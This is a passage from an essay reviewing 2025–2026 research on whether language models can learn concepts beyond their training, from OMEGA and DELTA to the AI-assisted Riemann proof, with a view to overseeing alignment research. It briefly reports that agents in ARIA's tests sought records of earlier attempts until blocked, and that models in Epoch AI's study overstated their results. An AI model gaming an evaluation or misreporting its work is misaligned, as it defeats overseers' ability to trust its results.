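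The leading models of early 2025 also failed on larger problems for reasons other than a missing idea. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training, and accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero as complexity rose. They also examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on finding the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine calculation. Calculation made up about 65% of the text in these answers at complexity level 1 but less than 40% at level 7, with guesses about the answer accounting for much of the difference. The calculations that remained were more often correct at the higher levels, so the model could still do the arithmetic.

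In the compositional tests, the model practised two skills in separate problems and then met problems that needed both. One pair consisted of finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

where the answer is x² + 1. Training produced no improvement on these. In other pairs, accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, and one skill involving rotated polygons started at 13% and gained nearly 70 points. The combinations mostly gained about 6 points or less. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

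The theorems about new combinations wouldn't have predicted success here. In the courier example, the delivery records had to link couriers with routes, but OMEGA's training problems never use both skills at once, so they contain no evidence of how the skills fit together. The polynomial test also requires more than combining skills, because the solver has to extend the idea of a common divisor from whole numbers to polynomials, which neither kind of training problem requires.

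The transformative tests use problems that resemble the training problems but on which the familiar method fails. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The solver can count case by case. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, but the solver can avoid counting them. An unlimited supply of letters would allow 3ⁿ words, and the limited supply rules out only the three words that repeat one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

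Accuracy on such problems was below 20% in most settings before training and often 0% afterwards. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method there, on easy variants where it happened to work. On matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative ones from 70% to 40%. Since the model had solved most of the transformative problems before training, it must already have had a method for them, which training on a different method apparently displaced.

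The shortcut in the word problem takes only a power and a subtraction, both of which a language model has encountered many times, so it is a method that has a short definition but was never used in training. OMEGA provides good evidence that rewarding a small model for one method doesn't lead it to another, even a short one, but little evidence about concepts that a model has never encountered.

### Learning a method from problems that need it

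Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do given enough attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this claim with DELTA, a successor to OMEGA that uses programming tasks. Some of the tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in any existing model's training data.

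They concentrated on puzzles where the factory must accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 other puzzles of the same type, it solved all 100.

Ordinary GRPO could not have achieved this. It reinforces attempts that score well above their group's average, so it can learn from one success in sixteen attempts but not from sixteen failures that all score the same. The researchers began by giving partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

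A score of zero in 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the model couldn't find a solution. If it succeeded once in every 20,000 attempts, it would still score zero on a test of that size about half the time. Training made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, which would include about 17 successes at the same rate. We therefore can't tell whether training created the method or made a very rare one common. The practical result for a developer is the same either way, because a model that seemed unable to solve the puzzles learned to solve them all.

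But every training puzzle needed the new method, and a computer checked every attempt, so the developers had trusted labels for the hard problems. An overseer of an open research question lacks such labels. Sun, Cao and colleagues also tested transfer to different problems, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Training helped with harder versions and with combinations, such as a rotating object inside a rotating box after practice with each separately. The model still failed on qualitatively different motion, such as special starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. The combinations may have worked better than OMEGA's because separate parts of a simulation program can handle the box and the object.

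Studies from 2026 conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it has learned separately. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) starts with a model that has seen solutions only to single-step programming tasks. After reinforcement learning in four configurations, the model solved at most 1% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Sampling 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks produced no correct program. When the initial examples included some two-step solutions, the model solved 20.4% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points, but this gain disappeared when the models with and without it each had 512 attempts, because it had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

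*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final output improved results on several tests of combination. Models trained to imitate solutions tended to reproduce familiar structures when they got new combinations wrong. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cites Yuan, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. These findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a combination that the model sometimes produces, so the result would depend on whether earlier training had enabled the model to produce it.

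### Zero, nine and seven

Zeng and colleagues withheld the number zero, whereas the experiments so far withheld methods. They trained small language models on 10,000 sums with two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and excluded every sum where 0 was one of the terms or the whole answer. The symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. Babylonian scribes similarly used a sign to distinguish 3,601, written 1-0-1 in base 60, from 61, written 1-1, but did not treat zero as a number.

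The models had either about 800,000 parameters or 124 million, the size of GPT-2. Some of the larger ones had first learned English from text without digits or mathematical symbols. None of the models learned to solve problems such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 from sums without zero, however long they trained. The researchers then mixed sums containing zero into the training data. With 64 of these, the larger model that had first learned English scored above 60%, and with 1,024 it scored above 90%. Models that had not first learned English needed roughly twice as many to reach the same accuracy.

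Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn, and the results weaken the case that the models lacked the concept of zero. The models transferred well to digits in the middle of the range and did worst on zero and nine. A model that can add the numbers from 1 to 8 hardly needs a new concept to add nine. When the researchers repeated the experiment in base 8, where seven is at the upper edge of the range instead of inside it, the models did worst on zero and seven.

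The researchers offer two explanations. Only the highest digit causes a carry when we add 1 to it, which might make it harder to learn. Alternatively, a model might work out an unfamiliar digit from its neighbours, and a digit in the middle has neighbours on both sides. In support of the second explanation, they found that the model's internal representation of a withheld digit resembled those of more of the other digits when that digit came from the middle of the range.

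Another test gives even stronger evidence against a missing concept as the cause. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, both already trained on large amounts of ordinary text that included arithmetic. They replaced all the digits and the plus, minus and equals signs with new symbols, then trained the models on the same kind of sums as before, so the new symbol for zero appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. These models failed too. Zero had appeared many times in their earlier training text, but the new sums provided too little evidence to connect it with the new symbol.

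Zeng and colleagues describe zero as a special case, and it may be one, because it is the only number that leaves others unchanged when added, whereas adding nine is much like adding eight. But their experiments can't separate the effect of this property from the effect of zero's position at the end of the range. If each number from −9 to 9 had its own symbol, zero would be in the middle, and a model's success or failure would be more informative. A few examples quickly repaired the failure, which also suggests that the models mainly lacked information about one symbol. This kind of repair could itself be used to test what a model is missing.

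### The same procedure in another form

A model can learn a concept and still fail to use it when it appears in an unfamiliar form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this with planning problems. Each problem lists steps, how long each one takes and which must come before others. The task is to find the shortest possible total time, and steps that don't depend on each other can happen at once.

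One example is mowing a lawn. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes. Checking the fuel then takes 5 minutes and checking the parts takes 15, and both must be finished before one can start the mower, which takes 5 minutes. Mowing takes 60. The two chains of dependent steps are

5 + 5 + 5 + 60 = 75 minutes and

5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

The longest chain sets the total, so the answer is 85 minutes.

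The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph (a list of steps with links between them), and as input to a Python function. All three versions have the same solution procedure. The researchers trained models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on one form at a time and tested them on all three. The models usually improved on the form they were trained on, but training on graphs or code did not reliably improve their results in English. For instance, a model trained on graphs answered 44 minutes instead of 34 on an English problem about buying headphones, because it added up all the times even though two of the steps could happen at once.

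Lin and colleagues compared changing the form of the problems with making them larger. They measured size by counting the steps and links in the graph, trained Qwen models on problems of size 14 or less, and tested them on larger problems in the same form. All but the simplest training method improved accuracy on the larger problems, although accuracy still fell as size increased. Training transferred almost not at all to problems in a different form, and sometimes made the models worse at them than before.

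This comparison makes it harder to infer from a failure that a model lacks a concept. Translating a problem from a graph into English adds no steps and requires no new planning procedure, yet it hindered these models more than adding steps did. A model that fails on an oversight target may likewise have learned everything it needs, but in another form.

Training on graphs did help when some training on English followed it. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English scored 78.2% on the English problems. The same model trained for 80 steps on English alone scored 69.8%, and one trained on English first and graphs second scored 43.1%. In the lawn problem, the model trained only on English checked one chain and answered 75 minutes, while the one trained on graphs first compared both chains and answered 85.

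Plentiful labels in a formal setting, such as computer-checked proofs, may therefore not be enough for overseeing arguments in prose. A few trusted labels on prose arguments could help out of proportion to their number. The researchers didn't train larger models because those already did reasonably well on the English problems, so this obstacle may matter less for the strongest current systems.

### Models trained only on old text

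Researchers have withheld the concepts of modern science from language models by training them only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be demanding because, as Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump*, Einstein had little observational data to work from.

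The largest such model in early 2026 was Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936.

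So far the team has run a more modest test, of whether Talkie can learn to program from examples. Its training text ends in 1930, before modern programming languages existed. The researchers showed it some Python functions and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved some, though far fewer than a model of the same design trained on the web. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. When the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

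Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that makes many small changes to an example could make the right one by chance. The examples in the prompt also supplied the Python vocabulary, so the model only had to use it in a new way.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another model, the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions without introducing modern ideas, they built the answers from passages in the old texts, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". When they asked the model about words whose meanings changed during industrialisation, it could produce both the older and the newer senses.

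Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, was trained on text from 1900 and earlier. It then learned to follow instructions by training on answers that modern language models wrote freely, which could have introduced later ideas. Luo and colleagues compared its replies with TypewriterLM's on 376 requests that a person before 1913 could have answered. A modern language model judged the replies and preferred GPT-1900's in 53.5% to 58% of cases, depending on the version of TypewriterLM.

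All these tests depend on keeping later text out of the training data, since one modern article could reveal the answer. Leaks are hard to prevent because a library may record a journal under the year it began, so volumes from decades later pass a date filter. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to this error, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Old books can also have modern introductions and footnotes. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency leaked into an earlier version of Talkie, and information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into the current one.

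One way to look for leaks is to measure how many bits per byte it takes to encode descriptions of historical events using a model's predictions. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it takes. For Talkie, the number rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoff dates of other historical models, but not for a modern model.

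They also asked each model to explain and date 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. In the table, the lower figure for each model counts answers with both the right year and correct details, and the higher figure also counts answers with correct details but without the right year. The last column gives each model's accuracy on difficult school science questions, measured before it was trained to follow instructions.

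| Model | Latest text | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% | 23.9% |

TypewriterLM's low scores on later events are only partial evidence that later text did not leak into its training data. It gave a fully correct answer for only 6.2% of the events that its training text could have covered, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Questions about events may also miss leaked ideas. Luo and colleagues point out that their tests could have missed social values from after 1913 in the training text.

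We can learn little from these models' failures, given their science scores. Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so GPT-1900 does no better than chance and TypewriterLM only slightly better. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, scores 51.6%. If a historical model can't answer school science questions, we can't tell from its failure to discover relativity whether the missing concepts were the obstacle. A success would be far more informative, provided researchers could rule out a leak.

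Larger historical models may make the test more useful. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Text quality is also a limit. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Even the planned model would be far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

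### Discovering the laws of an invented world

Researchers can test stronger models without retraining them by inventing facts that no text contains. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds whose scientific laws differ from those on Earth. Each world has about five hidden rules. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), AI agents use simulated instruments to explore each world for up to 24 hours, propose hypotheses, run experiments and submit a theory.

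The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of these rules were not found by any model. Scores had improved greatly over the previous six months, so OMEGA's results for models from early 2025 are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

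ARIA's scoring was generous in some respects. It counted each model's best run out of three in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so a model could include several guesses in its theory. But it gave no credit for partly correct rules. In early runs, some agents looked for the records of previous attempts, and the researchers had to block their access.

Unlike a model trained only on easy problems, these agents could gather evidence about the rules they had to find. If two theories fitted the results so far, an agent could run another experiment to choose between them. The successes therefore suggest that models can discover unfamiliar laws when they can test their ideas, but they are little evidence of what models would do without such feedback. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't enter future training data, which means outsiders can't tell whether any rule needs a new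 concept. A law that made gravity stronger with distance, for example, would need only familiar ones.

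## Whether open research questions need new concepts

The agents in ARIA's invented worlds were looking for rules that someone had already written. With an open research question, nobody knows the answer, or even whether existing concepts are enough to find it. If the answer needs a concept that training never supplied, premise 2 fails. Two papers from 2026 argue that some of the greatest discoveries needed new axioms or concepts of a kind that language models can't produce. Both came out before a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November of that year.

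### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy asks whether an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He concludes that a language model could not, for these reasons:

1. A physical theory rests on axioms, from which physicists deduce its predictions.
2. Nobody can deduce the axioms themselves, because deduction starts from them.
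3. Einstein didn't infer his axioms from patterns in data either, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data.
4. He therefore used a third kind of inference, abduction, which means guessing a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling.
5. Language models can deduce and can find patterns, but they have no means of making this kind of guess, which relied on imagining physical experience.

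The claim about data is the best supported. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Astronomers knew of one discrepancy, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce. Einstein started from a thought experiment instead. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor together, just as in a box at rest on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

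Zahavy thinks AI could do much of the remaining work. A model could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but abandoned them, because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They took two years to find the mistake. Zahavy expects a model could find such an error by systematically trying different subsets of the assumptions.

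His claim about what models lack is less convincing. He accepts that ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the leap to an explanation. But he thinks models lack the physical imagination behind Einstein's leap, and he proposes, for the physical sciences only, giving them simulated worlds in which they can intervene. Part of his evidence is that transformers struggle to recover the rules of arithmetic, which looks dated now that researchers have trained models to add 5,000-digit numbers.

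The equivalence principle can also be defined briefly in the physics of 1907. "No experiment inside a small closed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration" uses only terms that physicists of the time had. The geometry of curved spaces dates from the 1850s, and Grossmann could look it up. Of the three senses of absence, these ideas fit the one in which a concept is briefly definable but unused. Physicists had no reason to try them because they would have gained nothing on the data they had, just as a model gains nothing on easy problems from a concept it can do without.

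### Finding an example and building a theory

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) applies Zahavy's question to mathematics. It distinguishes problems that need a witness, an object whose existence settles the question, from problems that need a new organizing theory. For example, the number 9 is a witness that refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime.

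Gangloff's example of a new theory is Évariste Galois's work on equations of the fifth degree. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula solves all of them using only arithmetic and roots. Some can still be solved this way, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, which has the fifth root of 2 as a solution. Others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot, and listing more examples would not explain the difference.

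Galois considered the ways of rearranging an equation's five solutions that preserve every algebraic relation among them. Mathematicians now call this set of rearrangements a group. The first equation's group has 20 rearrangements, while the second's has all 120 possible ones. An equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots exactly when its group can be split into layers where the order of applying two rearrangements doesn't matter. The group of 20 splits into layers of 4 and 5 that meet this condition. The group of 120 splits into layers of 2 and 60, but order matters within the layer of 60, which can't be split further.

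Gangloff argues that current AI can find witnesses but can't build theories like Galois's. His main premise is that language models recombine moves they have learned, such as lemmas, constructions and fragments of informal reasoning, and search among the results. Such a search needs a fixed type of candidate. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that look for better mathematical constructions, start from a problem that already specifies what kind of object to look for. Galois's answer was a new kind of object. If Gangloff's premise is right, this kind of search could never produce one, however long it ran.

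He calls the premise a conjecture. His main evidence is that nearly all the headline results AI systems had found by themselves were witnesses. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb instead of a general procedure.

### Whether enough search would reach the same place

Gangloff argues that a bigger search covers one type of candidate more thoroughly but never adds another type. This is his reply to the objection that recombination may look limited only because nobody has done enough of it. He knows of no case where scaled-up search alone produced a new primitive, but he calls his position a bet he could lose.

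This reply is convincing for a program that can only vary a list of numbers, but less so for a language model, whose candidates are texts and can therefore contain definitions. A group can be defined in a few lines of Lean, and Gangloff himself accepts that every new definition is at some level built from existing primitives. So the space a model searches already contains Galois's idea, along with an enormous number of useless ones. Blind search would therefore fail, and success depends on how well the model judges which candidates to pursue.

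Gangloff reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers came to a similar view after working with the newest systems. Gowers thinks they search more widely than any mathematician but are no better at deciding what to discard. If this weakness of judgement is the main obstacle, it may shrink as models improve.

Gangloff also suggests that new concepts can be recognised in retrospect because they are typically short and let people prove things they couldn't prove before. Counterexamples, by contrast, are typically long and specific to their problems.

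### Two conjectures refuted by example

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its determinant is a constant other than zero.

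By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026) remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that checking this one takes hardly any time, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

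The unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946, is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has 4 others at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, it has 12, and the extra eight come from 3² + 4² = 5². If the spacing is 1/65, it has 36. Finer grids can therefore have more such pairs than any fixed multiple of n, but the number still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

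An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Disproving it required showing that better arrangements exist, so the result also fits Gangloff's description of a witness, although it takes an infinite family of arrangements rather than one.

Neither problem required anyone to build a theory, but a witness can still contain a new idea. Gangloff's example is the curve that Gerhard Frey constructed in the 1980s from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The curve belongs to a familiar class, but nothing in earlier work had suggested looking at that one. If brute force would have missed the Jacobian counterexample, something must have narrowed the search. The fact that the counterexample is a witness doesn't show whether that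 was a standard technique or a new one.

### The ingredients of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because it is a claim about infinitely many points, so no single example could prove it. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

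The Riemann Hypothesis result is also harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says one could suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance as a warning sign.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the argument as one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over powers of primes, adjusted so that their main trend cancels out. It bounds certain combinations of these sums by about x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small, throughout ranges of x that can begin arbitrarily far out.

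If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the sum would sometimes rise to roughly the size of x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰ that is 10¹², a hundred times √x, and the ratio grows with x. For small enough ε, the estimate therefore rules out any zero with real part above 1/2. A known symmetry pairs every zero below 1/2 with one above, so there are none below either.

If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely in the hard estimate. That part uses established tools: chains of about √x theta lifts (which carry highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms from one setting to another), Galois representations, and bounds like those of Iwasawa theory.

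The strategy also has a precedent in a method Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s for a related problem about counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. He built a polynomial with every solution as a repeated root. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, but the long chain of theta lifts provides a substitute.

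Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no sign that the proof depends on a new type of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to help sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. By his measure, the Riemann proof was spread over 12 fields, more than any of the others, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. These figures show how widely the proof draws on different fields, but they can't reveal a new concept, because a file about an unfamiliar concept would still be put into one of the 35 fields.

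Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao said a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. A new connection seems to have been enough. But about five weeks before the proof, Tao thought the hypothesis was out of AI's reach and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. If a leading expert can be so wrong about how close existing methods are to solving a precisely stated problem, an overseer can't rely on such judgements for vaguer questions.

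The proof also shows a gap in Gangloff's division, which puts witnesses on one side and both universal claims and new organizing theories on the other. The proof settles a universal claim, apparently without building a new theory.

Mathematicians could still change their minds about this, since they are only beginning to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), derives the main inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. Gangloff identifies a new concept by whether it opens up further results, so mathematicians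 may eventually find something in the proof that deserves its own name.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge had hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation. Claude then took over more and more of the argument and suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be. McBurnett quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

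Other mathematicians find it hard to divide the credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. It is also unclear how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

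A person did much of the work of choosing which simpler setting to imitate, so we can't tell whether Claude would have found the proof alone. That choice takes the kind of judgement at which Gowers finds models no better than people.

### How 17 million lines became 76,000

The first version of the proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the shorter proof establishes the same five theorems and passes every check.

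New concepts could explain a roughly 200-fold reduction, since thirty definitions were enough to fit a billion additions on a page. But the first version could also have been repetitive.

Unused material does not explain the proof's length. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who deleted everything the final theorems didn't use could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. It would have had about 16 million lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* also found that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file.

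According to Jay, only 6.6% of the first version was the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. This partly explains the first version's length, but the second version also had to build whatever tools it used.

Jay quotes Sernau's partial description of the method. Sernau replaced definitions with what they stood for, which produced a very long, flat proof, then looked for simplifications and repackaged the result. This let him simplify across files. For example, if one file proves a fact for even numbers and another proves it for odd numbers, someone who sees both may notice that a single proof covers both cases. A program that looks only for unused code would keep both files, because both are used. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed the material on Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem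 in number theory.

On this evidence, most of the shortening probably came from removing redundancy, and some came from better arguments. Repackaging the proof may have introduced new definitions, but Sernau doesn't mention any new mathematical concept. Line counts are also a poor guide to how many ideas a proof contains, since the readable version is about four times as long as the compact one. That makes it hard to apply Gangloff's contrast between long witnesses and short concepts to a proof that shrank so much in five days.

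According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty is a sign of this. If he is right, the missing concepts weren't needed to prove the theorem, but people may need them to understand why it is true.

### Research on AI itself

AI systems have done much worse at research on AI, which is closer to what an overseer of alignment work would have to judge. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

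At least part of the models' difficulty must have been in getting the human method to work, not just in thinking of it. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had already been exposed to the method. If a missing idea had been the only obstacle, these models should have succeeded, but they did better without fully solving the task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to support a general conclusion. The rejections also don't establish that the agents were missing a concept, since an agent that has every concept it needs can still test the wrong thing or draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

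The work in these studies was also harder to check than the mathematics. Lean can check every step of a proof, while Epoch AI's models had to run costly experiments and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to satisfy expert judges. This difference in feedback may therefore explain the contrast between success in mathematics and failure in AI research better than a need for new concepts does.

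### Why the proofs don't test easy-to-hard training

The mathematical results support premise 2 less strongly than they would if the models had trained only on easy problems. Zador attributes the breadth of the Riemann proof to AI's training on the literature of every field. That literature covers theta lifts and Iwasawa theory, so Claude didn't have to invent them. A fairer test would use a model that had never read about such tools, but existing models trained only on old text are still far too weak for it.

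The proofs also came with a trusted label. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that on the day of the announcement, all 175,187 files compiled and two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. People could therefore know the proof was correct before anyone had read it through. Yudkowsky, as quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. That prediction doesn't cover questions nobody can test, which are the ones easy-to-hard training is meant for.

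The question of whether an experiment shows that a model is honest is of this kind, because it has no exact statement for a computer to check. Gangloff's closest example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which turned the informal practice of a clerk calculating by fixed rules into the exact notion of a Turing machine. Gangloff thinks the hardest part for AI is noticing that a practice is worth formalizing, but people have already noticed this about honesty. A model could propose exact definitions and score each one by how much follows from it, which Gangloff considers the easier part.

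This kind of scoring works fairly well in mathematics because people can check the theorems that follow from a definition. A definition of honesty might also lead to many theorems, yet leave out a form of deception nobody had thought of. Proving more theorems from the definition wouldn't reveal the omission.

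## Whether subtle code bugs need new concepts

Checking code for subtle bugs is in one respect easier than checking a claim about a model's honesty, because a programming language has exact rules for what each line does. Someone who knew the rules and had enough time could trace what a program does with any input. Reviewers still miss bugs for several reasons, and extrapolation theory covers only some of those reasons.

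### What makes a bug hard to see

The cause of a bug may be far from its effect. Suppose a program opens a file near the top, closes it a thousand lines later, and then closes it again in another part of the code. Each line looks fine alone. This difficulty is close to an axis that extrapolation theory covers. If we write "(" wherever the program opens the file and ")" wherever it closes it, the five-line bracket checker will detect a file that the program closes twice or never closes, no matter how far apart the brackets are. But this works only for code that runs from top to bottom. Branches and loops change the order in which lines run, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether a given line will ever run.

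Models seem to find flaws harder to spot when they are spread across several lines of code. *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B was right every time about missing permission checks and about passwords written into the code, which are visible in a single line. It was right 72.7% of the time about loops that query a database repeatedly, a flaw that no single line reveals. But recognizing that flaw also takes some knowledge of how database libraries work, so its spread across lines may not be the only reason it was harder.

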